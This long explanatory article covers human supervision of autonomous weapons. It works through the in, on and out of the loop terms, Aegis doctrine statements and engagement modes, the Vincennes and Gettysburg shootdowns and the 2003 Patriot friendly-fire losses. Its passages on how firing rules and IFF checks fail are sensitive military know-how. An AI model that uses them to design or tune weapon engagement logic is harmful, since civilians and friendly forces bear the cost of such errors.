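# Human supervision of autonomous weapons and the "battle manager" model

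## What it means to supervise an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. A few such weapons are old, such as naval mines, which date from before the twentieth century, and the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades against incoming missiles. Armed forces now want many more autonomous weapons and cannot put a person behind each one. They are therefore moving people from aiming and firing single weapons to supervising groups of machines, which find, choose and attack targets within limits that people set beforehand. One name for this supervisor is "battle manager". How much the supervisor decides varies widely between systems.

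In a hypothetical case, a crew guarding an airfield sees something small on its radar, coming in low from the north. The crew must work through what soldiers call the kill chain: find the object, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack, attack, and check the result.

A gunner working by hand watches the radar, picks up binoculars, decides that an object is an attack drone, aims and fires. A system with its own sensors and software can find the object, classify it as a drone, track it and mark it with a red symbol on a screen. In one setting, the gun fires only if an operator presses a key to approve the shot. In another, it fires eight seconds after the symbol appears unless the operator presses a key to veto it. If the operator does nothing because she is busy, unsure or asleep, the gun fires only in the second setting.

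Human supervision of weapons is usually described in terms of "the loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. A human is in the loop if she must approve each attack, on the loop if she can veto attacks, and out of the loop if she plays no part after activation. Official American terminology calls the first kind of weapon semi-autonomous and the second an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* gives a real example of each of the three kinds. It describes the Patriot air defence system as one that can select a target but will not engage until a human presses a button. Phalanx, a ship's gun against missiles, fires unless someone presses an abort button. A mine has no button for approving or stopping an attack.

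DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should drop these terms, partly because whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, and on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with a drone that takes orders from the pilot of a nearby fighter. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The legal writer James Baker holds that a human is always in it somehow, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine.

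DiNapoli's other complaint, that the terms set no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement, seems more serious. The Army's C-RAM, for example, detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, so a human is formally in the loop, but a former operator described the job as approaching "the limits of what humans can react to". Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a human added at the end of such a process may be merely ornamental.

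A finer scale helps. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involved.

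"In the loop" covers the first three levels, which give the operator very different jobs. Sharkey, who chaired a campaign group against autonomous weapons, finds level 3 unacceptable and cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One experiment on one interface is weak evidence for ruling out every approval system, but it does show that requiring an operator's approval doesn't guarantee that the operator exercises judgment.

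### The supervisor's five tasks

Engineers had a theory of this kind of work long before armed drones made it urgent. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues called it supervisory control, by analogy with an office supervisor who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

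The computer also closes the control loop. A thermostat, the simplest example, repeatedly measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater while the person who set the dial does something else. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reserve the strict sense of "supervisory control" for systems like this, in which the computer acts on new information with only "blanket authorization" from the human. An autonomous weapon fits that description closely because it senses, aims, fires and corrects its aim in an inner loop that doesn't include a person.

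The human has five tasks around that inner loop. For the gun at the airfield, *planning* means deciding what the gun is for tonight, such as protecting the runway against drones when two friendly helicopters are due at midnight. *Instructing* means turning the plan into settings, such as the sector, the hours, the speeds and sizes that count as a drone, and whether the gun needs approval to fire or fires unless vetoed. *Monitoring* means watching what the gun tracks and making small adjustments. *Intervening* means interrupting the automatic cycle to hold fire or take manual control. *Learning* means reviewing the recordings afterwards and changing the next plan. The human monitors on a cycle of seconds, but what they learn may take weeks to reach the settings.

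Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosing the problem as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. For weapons, this may well be the hardest step. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system at once, and that the layers that keep details out of the way in normal operation also hide them when something goes wrong. Trust complicates diagnosis further, because operators act on how trustworthy the system seems, which may be far from how trustworthy it is. The report cites research in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to an algorithm despite readily available evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

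In the theory, one supervisor and one computer can serve many low-level controllers, which appeals to a force short of people. But the theory was developed largely around machinery that tolerates small delays. A plant operator who notices a drifting temperature late can often still correct it, but a shell can't be recalled after it is fired. Supervising a gun therefore depends more on planning and instructing, before there is any target to look at.

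### Two kinds of battle manager

"Battle manager" was already a job title before people applied it to the supervisors of autonomous weapons. Coleman (2022), who commanded the US Air Force wing that trains people for this work, places it within command and control in *Command and Control Terms of Reference*. Command is the authority to tell someone what to do, and control is the act of telling them. Battle management is command and control at the tactical level, and American joint doctrine describes it as determining "where, when, and with which force to apply capabilities against specific threats". A battle manager might decide where to send the next pair of fighters when several areas need help. She doesn't need command authority herself, as long as she acts within her commander's authority.

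The newer sense appears in drone programmes. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), for instance, describes a pilot who becomes "a battle manager supervising multiple airborne platforms" while software does the dogfighting.

Supervising autonomous weapons and directing crewed fighters look alike on a screen but differ at the moment of firing. When an air battle manager sends two fighters towards an intruder, the flight lead picks the tactic and a pilot releases the missile. Coleman is explicit that directing an intercept in this way is not battle management. After the manager gives the instruction, a trained person in the cockpit can still look, doubt and refuse. If software replaces the crew, nobody can do this unless the designers give the decision to fire to the manager, who never had to make it in the older job.

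A caption in Air University's *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo* praises an air battle manager at a 2025 exercise as an "offensive coordinator" of air combat, a reference to the football coach who calls the plays. DiNapoli uses the same comparison to ask whether calling a play puts the coach *in* the play, and answers that it probably does not. The distinction hardly matters when the players are human.

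### Rules, intent and delegation

A supervisor works within several kinds of rules, which people often confuse. The law of armed conflict requires every force to attack only military targets, take precautions, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Policy is a government's standing instruction to its own forces, such as the American requirement, which Scharre (2023) quotes, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Doctrine is what a force teaches about how to fight well. Rules of engagement are orders that say when, where and against whom troops may use force.

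In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". The Pentagon's account of the briefing attributed the requirement to the rules of engagement. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no American policy requires a human in the loop, although officials and foreign leaders often cite one. Both statements can be true, because rules of engagement can require what policy does not. Confusing the two matters because whoever issues the rules of engagement can loosen them for the next operation without changing the policy.

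Military doctrine favours delegation. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result wanted, and it guides subordinates when their orders don't cover a situation. Mission command is the practice of relying on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023), which traces the idea to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, has commanders direct "what" and "why" and leaves subordinates to devise "how". It gives an example of delayed approval from Bosnia in March 1994. French troops serving with the United Nations came under artillery fire near Bihać, and two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help, but the UN envoy whose approval they needed spent hours seeking a political solution. By the time the approval came, many French soldiers had been injured, and bad weather, poor communications and the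 difficulty of finding the guns again ended the mission. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) also argues for sharing information across the whole force and distributing judgment to subordinate commanders within the commander's intent.

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, expect autonomous systems to become team members in a functional sense, and armies speak of human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task and each does the parts it does better. But an autonomous weapon is a poor match for a subordinate under mission command, which relies on subordinates understanding the purpose of their orders. A captain ordered to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross will not shell the refugees to hold it, even if nobody thought to forbid it. A gun given a sector and a list of target types has no such understanding to restrain it.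 More capable software may narrow that gap, but accountability would remain a problem, because the doctrine holds commanders to account for what they delegate and nobody can discipline a gun as they would a human subordinate.

### Strategic intent and the lethal decision

"Human responsibility" in war can refer to strategic intent (why a country is fighting and how far it is willing to go) or to the lethal decision (whether to attack this target now). A system can keep people in charge of one but not the other. In Coleman's scheme, presidents and defence secretaries direct campaigns at the strategic level, while clearing an aircraft to drop a bomb belongs to the lowest tactical level.

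Suppose a government orders its navy to keep a strait open and forbids any strike on the far shore. Ministers debate the order, set its limits and can end it at any time. At sea, autonomous boats select which craft to sink, and no human reviews the targets first. The boats sink a fishing vessel that matches the profile of a minelayer. Humans controlled the strategic intent throughout, but nobody decided to sink that vessel.

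In a hypothetical case, analysts approve every strike individually, with good pictures and time to think. Software chooses which targets they see and ranks them by how easily the force can hit them. Approvals rise from forty a day to four hundred, and the easy targets are increasingly close to a neighbouring country's supply depots. Each approval is defensible on its own, but together they widen the war without anyone having decided to do so.

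Official language does not always distinguish the two. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, forbids American agencies to use AI to remove the "human in the loop" from actions critical to the President's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. This rule protects strategic intent in the most serious case, but it does not apply to the gun at the airfield.

### How long a veto takes

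Whether a human on the loop can make the lethal decision is partly a matter of arithmetic. To stop an attack she has to notice it, understand it and act, all before the weapon commits:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time before the weapon commits*

Time to act runs from the moment the display first shows what the weapon is about to attack to the last moment when an order to abort still works. It includes any delay on the radio link. The numbers below are invented.

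| | Drone over a road, about to attack a truck | Ship's gun, about to fire at a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Understand | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Act | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Total needed | 50 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time before the weapon commits | 90 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Margin | 40 seconds to spare | 3 seconds short |

The drone's operator has a real veto because she can zoom in, see that the truck is carrying water, and call off the attack. The gun's operator has no real veto, and better training will hardly help. She has four seconds, and understanding the situation alone takes five, even if she notices it instantly and already has her finger on the key. She can press it in time only by skipping that step. Sharkey describes the fast, automatic reasoning that takes its place, which suppresses doubt and ignores evidence that is not in view, so a man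 firing a rifle at a wolf among his goats looks like a fighter.

Even in the slow case, the operator can run out of time if two drones find trucks at the same moment. If she checks them one after the other, she finishes the second check after 100 seconds, ten seconds too late. One person supervising many machines can therefore lose a veto she would have had over any one of them.

Sharkey rejects level 4, the time-limited veto. That seems too strong if the only concern is timing, since ten minutes would give most operators long enough to deliberate. But Sharkey also objects that under a veto the attack goes ahead by default, whereas the law presumes in favour of protecting civilians when there is doubt, and a longer window doesn't change that. More time also helps little if the screen shows only a red symbol, or if the link drops before the abort order arrives.

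A human still decides whether to switch on the ship's gun, in which waters, for how long, and what it must never shoot at. She has to make these decisions before she knows what the radar will show.

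## Aegis warships and firing rules written in advance

Captains of American cruisers and destroyers put decisions of this kind in writing. Their ships carry Aegis, a combat system dating from 1983 that connects the radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system, "from detection to kill", with a radar that can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. The crew controls the central computer, Command and Decision, through "doctrine statements". According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, these "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions".

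### Why the time runs out

In 1987 two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. An Exocet can fly so low that the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. If one appears 15 nautical miles away, flying at 560 knots, it will hit the ship in about 96 seconds.

For his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre watched sailors at the Navy's Aegis school in Virginia fire at a simulated target by hand. This took well under a minute. If it takes 45 seconds, a crew facing one missile fires with 51 seconds left before impact. If four missiles appear at once and one team deals with them in turn, it fires at the second with 6 seconds left, which is too late to be much use, and never reaches the other two. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the school, told Scharre that manual control works well against "one or two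 missiles or threats". He said the watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats.

### Four modes and a key

Aegis has four settings for engaging a track, which is the Navy's word for an object that the radar is following.

| Mode | The computer's part | The crew's part |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Works out the shot and fires |
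| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Must still act before anything fires |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and fires | Can stop it |

In the demonstration, Semi-Auto cut the time to fire by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds. Only Auto-Special moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. A captain can also mix the modes, using one statement to apply Auto SM to aircraft and another to apply Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning.

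Work on these statements begins months before a ship sails. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the expected missions, the intelligence and the region, then recommends statements to the captain for approval. Some are for times when the crew can evaluate each threat carefully, and others are for saturation, when there are too many threats to do so. The captain can bring up a package of these saturation statements with one button. When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew runs the statements with the weapons disabled to see whether local traffic would trigger them. Only the captain may activate a statement for live use, or delegate that power in written orders to the tactical action officer on watch. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with none active, as long as they were tested and ready.

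The crew disables the weapons with the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is out, or its light is red, no voltage can reach the missiles, whatever the computer has calculated. Turning the key to green makes the weapons live. During the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until a simulated threat appeared, turned it to green, and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. Galluch then had the crew fire another missile and destroy it in mid-flight.

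Scharre concludes that these sailors were not surrendering their decisions to the machine. That seems right for a single target, because turning the key for each threat amounts to approving each shot. The crew was using an on-the-loop mode while keeping a human in the loop. But the Navy has Auto-Special for attacks in which missiles arrive from several sides at once. In such an attack, the crew would have to leave the key at green, and the computer would fire at anything that matched the statement.

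### One statement and three tracks

A statement can draw on what Aegis records about each track, including its speed, altitude, course and range. Aegis also records the answer to an identification signal known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe". The ship sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. An invented statement might read:

> In Auto-Special, engage any track within 15 nautical miles that is flying faster than 450 knots, below 300 feet, on a course that will pass within 1 mile of this ship, and that gives no friendly reply.

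Three tracks come within range:

| Condition | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than 450 knots | 560 knots: yes | 380 knots: no | 480 knots: yes |
| Below 300 feet | 50 feet: yes | 12,000 feet: no | 250 feet: yes |
| Passing within 1 mile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly reply | No reply: yes | Civilian code: yes | No reply: yes |
| Result | **Engaged** | **Not engaged** | **Engaged** |

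Suppose an Aegis warship is tracking a cruise missile, an airliner climbing out of a nearby airport straight towards the ship, and a friendly fighter with a broken transponder chasing a drone at low level. Aegis fires at the fighter because it meets every condition in the firing rules. The captain could add an exception for the direction from which friendly aircraft usually return, but a cruise missile from that direction would then get through unless someone on watch caught it in time.

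### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, which differ greatly. The tapes show that Aegis tracked an aircraft that climbed steadily past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots and answered with a civilian code throughout. The ship reported afterwards that it had shot down an F-14 fighter descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

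The first mistake was about the airliner's identity. The identification supervisor briefly saw a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but his IFF equipment stayed set to receive signals from near the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another sailor labelled the track as one on the large display. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge it.

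In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator began to call out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way rejects information that doesn't fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator had confused altitude with range, which was falling. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, and Rogers's large screens could not show live altitude. One sailor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the tapes at a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

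People made the decisions about firing at every stage. Rogers told the task force commander that he meant to engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The ship sent repeated warnings on two distress frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty thought this was probably because the airliner's pilot was busy with his climb and with air traffic control. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar from the aircraft. He turned the firing key when it was about ten miles away, some four minutes after he first heard of it. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

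The Vincennes had an experienced officer who considered the individual target and was willing to wait, which is what advocates of human control usually ask for. He failed because his own crew had given him a false account of the target. Fogarty wrote that a captain relying only on the system's data "might not have engaged".

Scharre goes further and argues that an Aegis system running well-written doctrine should not have fired. He contrasts the case with that of the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after trusting automation too much. His argument works for a rule based on speed and altitude, like the invented one above, which would have spared the airliner. It is weaker for a rule based on identity, because the crew had already entered the track as an F-14, and the computer would have acted on their mistake.

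The outcome would also have depended on the rules the captain wrote. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. He considered an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, kept closing and ignored warnings to be a threat at any altitude. If a captain had put that reasoning into a doctrine statement, Aegis would have fired on Flight 655 automatically. But General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more likely to be right, because Rogers had already held his fire once.

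After the engagement, Crowe first gave the public the crew's version of events. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that he had described the plane as diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. In his later review, he noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment".

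### The Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi drones and missiles launched from Yemen. The cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The Associated Press (2024) reported that rescuers recovered both, one with minor injuries. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

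The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the equipment faults that Navy investigators found behind the error. The ship kept losing Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Its IFF equipment failed intermittently, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Navy officials later said that the IFF problem affected the whole fleet and that the service had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

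Procedural failures began well before that night. The Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence but had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and had no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser's watch team believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets went into the system as "unknown". Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

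The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and, aboard the cruiser, of "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for subordinates speaking up. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The investigators still put most of the blame on the captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him.

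The Vincennes had accurate data, but its crew misreported it. On the Gettysburg, some of the data was bad, so a rule that treated a missing friendly reply as a reason to fire would have been no safer than the captain. An alert crew could have been safer than either. Investigators quoted by The Washington Times (2025) said "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly, and a person can combine such clues even when no rule mentions them.

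Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like the Vincennes incident had happened in nearly thirty years of Aegis operations. He credited this to constant practice and to crews who distrust their own automation. The Gettysburg incident ended that record but is consistent with his explanation, because the ship's crew had not practiced enough with the carrier group and trusted its equipment too much.

### Judgment before the engagement

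Galluch maintains that even in Auto-Special "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". On this view, the captain has made the decision early and the computer carries it out. Deciding early has considerable advantages. A captain approving a doctrine statement has advisers, intelligence and time to test it, whereas Rogers made his final choice in under a minute, as books slid off the desks and a sailor shouted altitudes. The statement is also the captain's own, while the Patriot crews of 2003 could only choose among a few modes whose rules the designers had written years before.

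The objection is that a captain cannot foresee every case. She approves a description, and sooner or later something she would never have chosen to attack will match it. In the invented example, she decided to destroy cruise missiles but made no decision about Track C itself.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts Aegis among the weapons that can engage targets without a human under defined conditions. It argues that once a force has fielded a system, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". This is true of a large screen that can't show altitude, or of faulty IFF software across a fleet, because no captain can fix either during a battle. But the claim is too strong for doctrine statements, which a captain can revise for each deployment.

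How much the objection matters depends on the target and on how long the statement stays active. Very few harmless things fly towards a warship at 560 knots, 50 feet above the water, so a captain who authorises fire on that description has foreseen nearly everything that will fit it, and her decision counts as a judgment made in advance. A description of a hostile aircraft at middle altitude near a shared airport is much less reliable. Fogarty warned that an attacker could use a civilian code and a commercial air corridor, so no set of conditions on the radar track would separate attackers from airliners. A captain who activates a statement for ten minutes during an attack can rely on what she knows about the sky that night, but if she leaves it on for a week, she is guessing about traffic she hasn't seen.

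When a firing rule produces the wrong result, Aegis depends on the people aboard, who can turn the key to red or destroy a missile in flight. Scharre asked Galluch what he would think of a ship with Auto-Special on, the key at green and nobody aboard. It was the only question in a four-hour interview that Galluch couldn't answer at once. He eventually said the Navy would have to "build a little, test a little", and should expect something like another Vincennes at the start.

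## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

Unlike an Aegis captain, the soldiers who took Patriot batteries to the Persian Gulf in 2003 had to use firing rules that engineers had written. Patriot is the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three men in them.

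### What the crew sees

Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In both modes, the radar detects an object, and the software compares its flight path with stored profiles and sends an IFF query. The screen then shows a symbol for the object's apparent type, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew never sees the object itself, but can compare the symbol with reports from headquarters and other radars if its communications work. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

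Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic control made sense for Safeguard because hardly any friendly aircraft fly that high and missing a warhead would be disastrous. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly all day. Hawley worked on early studies that found the firing logic too "brittle" for this, meaning that it could not handle ambiguous cases reliably, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to direct each step of an engagement. The Army was pleased with the results and began to rely on automatic mode after the war.

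### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired. The interceptor killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

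The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that Patriot displayed the wrong symbol for the Tornado because its stored profile of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. The system's designers had based the profile on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry board thought they should have narrowed it to the known threat from Iraq.

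A friendly reply would still have saved the aircraft, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had never loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning that the crew was working on its own.

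The crew broke no rules. Its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the Army had trained it to fire early and "to trust the Patriot system". The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed, but the crew didn't wait long enough for that to happen. A minute is a fairly long time for a veto in air defence, but this crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against.

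### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot's equipment correctly warned him of the radar, but he assumed that it was Iraqi and fired a missile at the battery. The crew that shot down the Tornado had made much the same mistake. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with the battery, thought at first that Iraqi mortars were hitting it. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Riggs also recalls that operators sometimes saw incoming ballistic missiles on their screens that did not exist.

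After the loss of the Tornado, some commanders wanted another check before any shot. They left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight to find the missile, but detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was killed while flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

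An investigation by Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary's statement that the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor. In this version, people meant to fire but misidentified the target, which conflicts with Hawley's account that nobody had yet decided to fire.

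Hawley's version seems more convincing, since he helped lead the Army's later work on the shootings and he explains how a readiness order became a launch. It also fits a theory from Theodore Postol, a long-standing critic of Patriot. Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals and created false targets. If so, agreement between two batteries was much weaker evidence than it appeared, because the same interference could have produced both reports.

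An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. The standby rule was meant to put a human decision before every shot, but it meant that a routine order could launch an interceptor.

### Four thousand friendly flights for each missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had done well against its intended targets. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

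With a ratio like that, even a very accurate classifier produces a lot of false targets:

*false targets = friendly flights × false alarm rate*

*share of targets that are real = real missiles ÷ (real missiles + false targets)*

Suppose that the system recognises all nine missiles and gets one look at each friendly flight. The false alarm rates below are invented.

| Friendly flights classified as missiles | False targets | Real missiles | Share of targets that are real |
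|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |

In the middle row, the software correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly aircraft, but about four in five of its missile symbols are wrong. An operator who has heard only the first figure will trust a missile symbol far too much.

The ratio also shows why IFF matters. A friendly aircraft becomes a false target only if it resembles a missile and fails to give a friendly reply. If one flight in 100 looks like a missile and IFF fails independently one time in 100, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, which gives about four false targets in the whole war. If IFF instead fails one time in ten, there are 41. The board reported that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

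This ratio is a simplification, because many flights never came near a Patriot, while others passed several of the 60 or so batteries. The board thought the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. The count of nine enemy missiles may also be too low. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, cites a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that crews let another six go because of where they were going to land. Counting those six lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1, which hardly changes the argument. Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but those losses accounted for two of the American batteries' eleven engagements.

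Safeguard's designers had expected the opposite ratio, with many warheads and almost no friendly traffic, so nearly every alarm would be real. The board made a similar point about Patriot, saying that its largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were "a poor match" in Iraq.

### Supervising as a different job

In 2004 the Army's chief of air defence artillery, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the files, interviewing people and watching crews train. Hawley later described the findings for a wider readership in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated every function they could and left crews to monitor the system, and the crews trusted the automation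 without checking it. Hawley avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them to do.

His main claim is that supervising a weapon is a different job from operating one and is usually harder to learn. Someone who works each step of an engagement by hand keeps track of what is in the sky because she needs to know it for the next step. A supervisor may have nothing to do for hours. When something goes wrong, she has to work out what is in the sky in a minute or less, using skills she seldom practices. She also has to know how the software classifies objects, or she will have no reason to doubt a symbol on her screen.

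More automation therefore calls for more expertise, but after 1991 the Army reduced both the experience level of Patriot crews and their training. The training that remained relied on what the Army's own board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills". A drill teaches a crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile symbol with no IFF reply, and the crew that shot down the Tornado followed the drill correctly. Hawley argues that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system". He had warned the Army about all this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He says one of the investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

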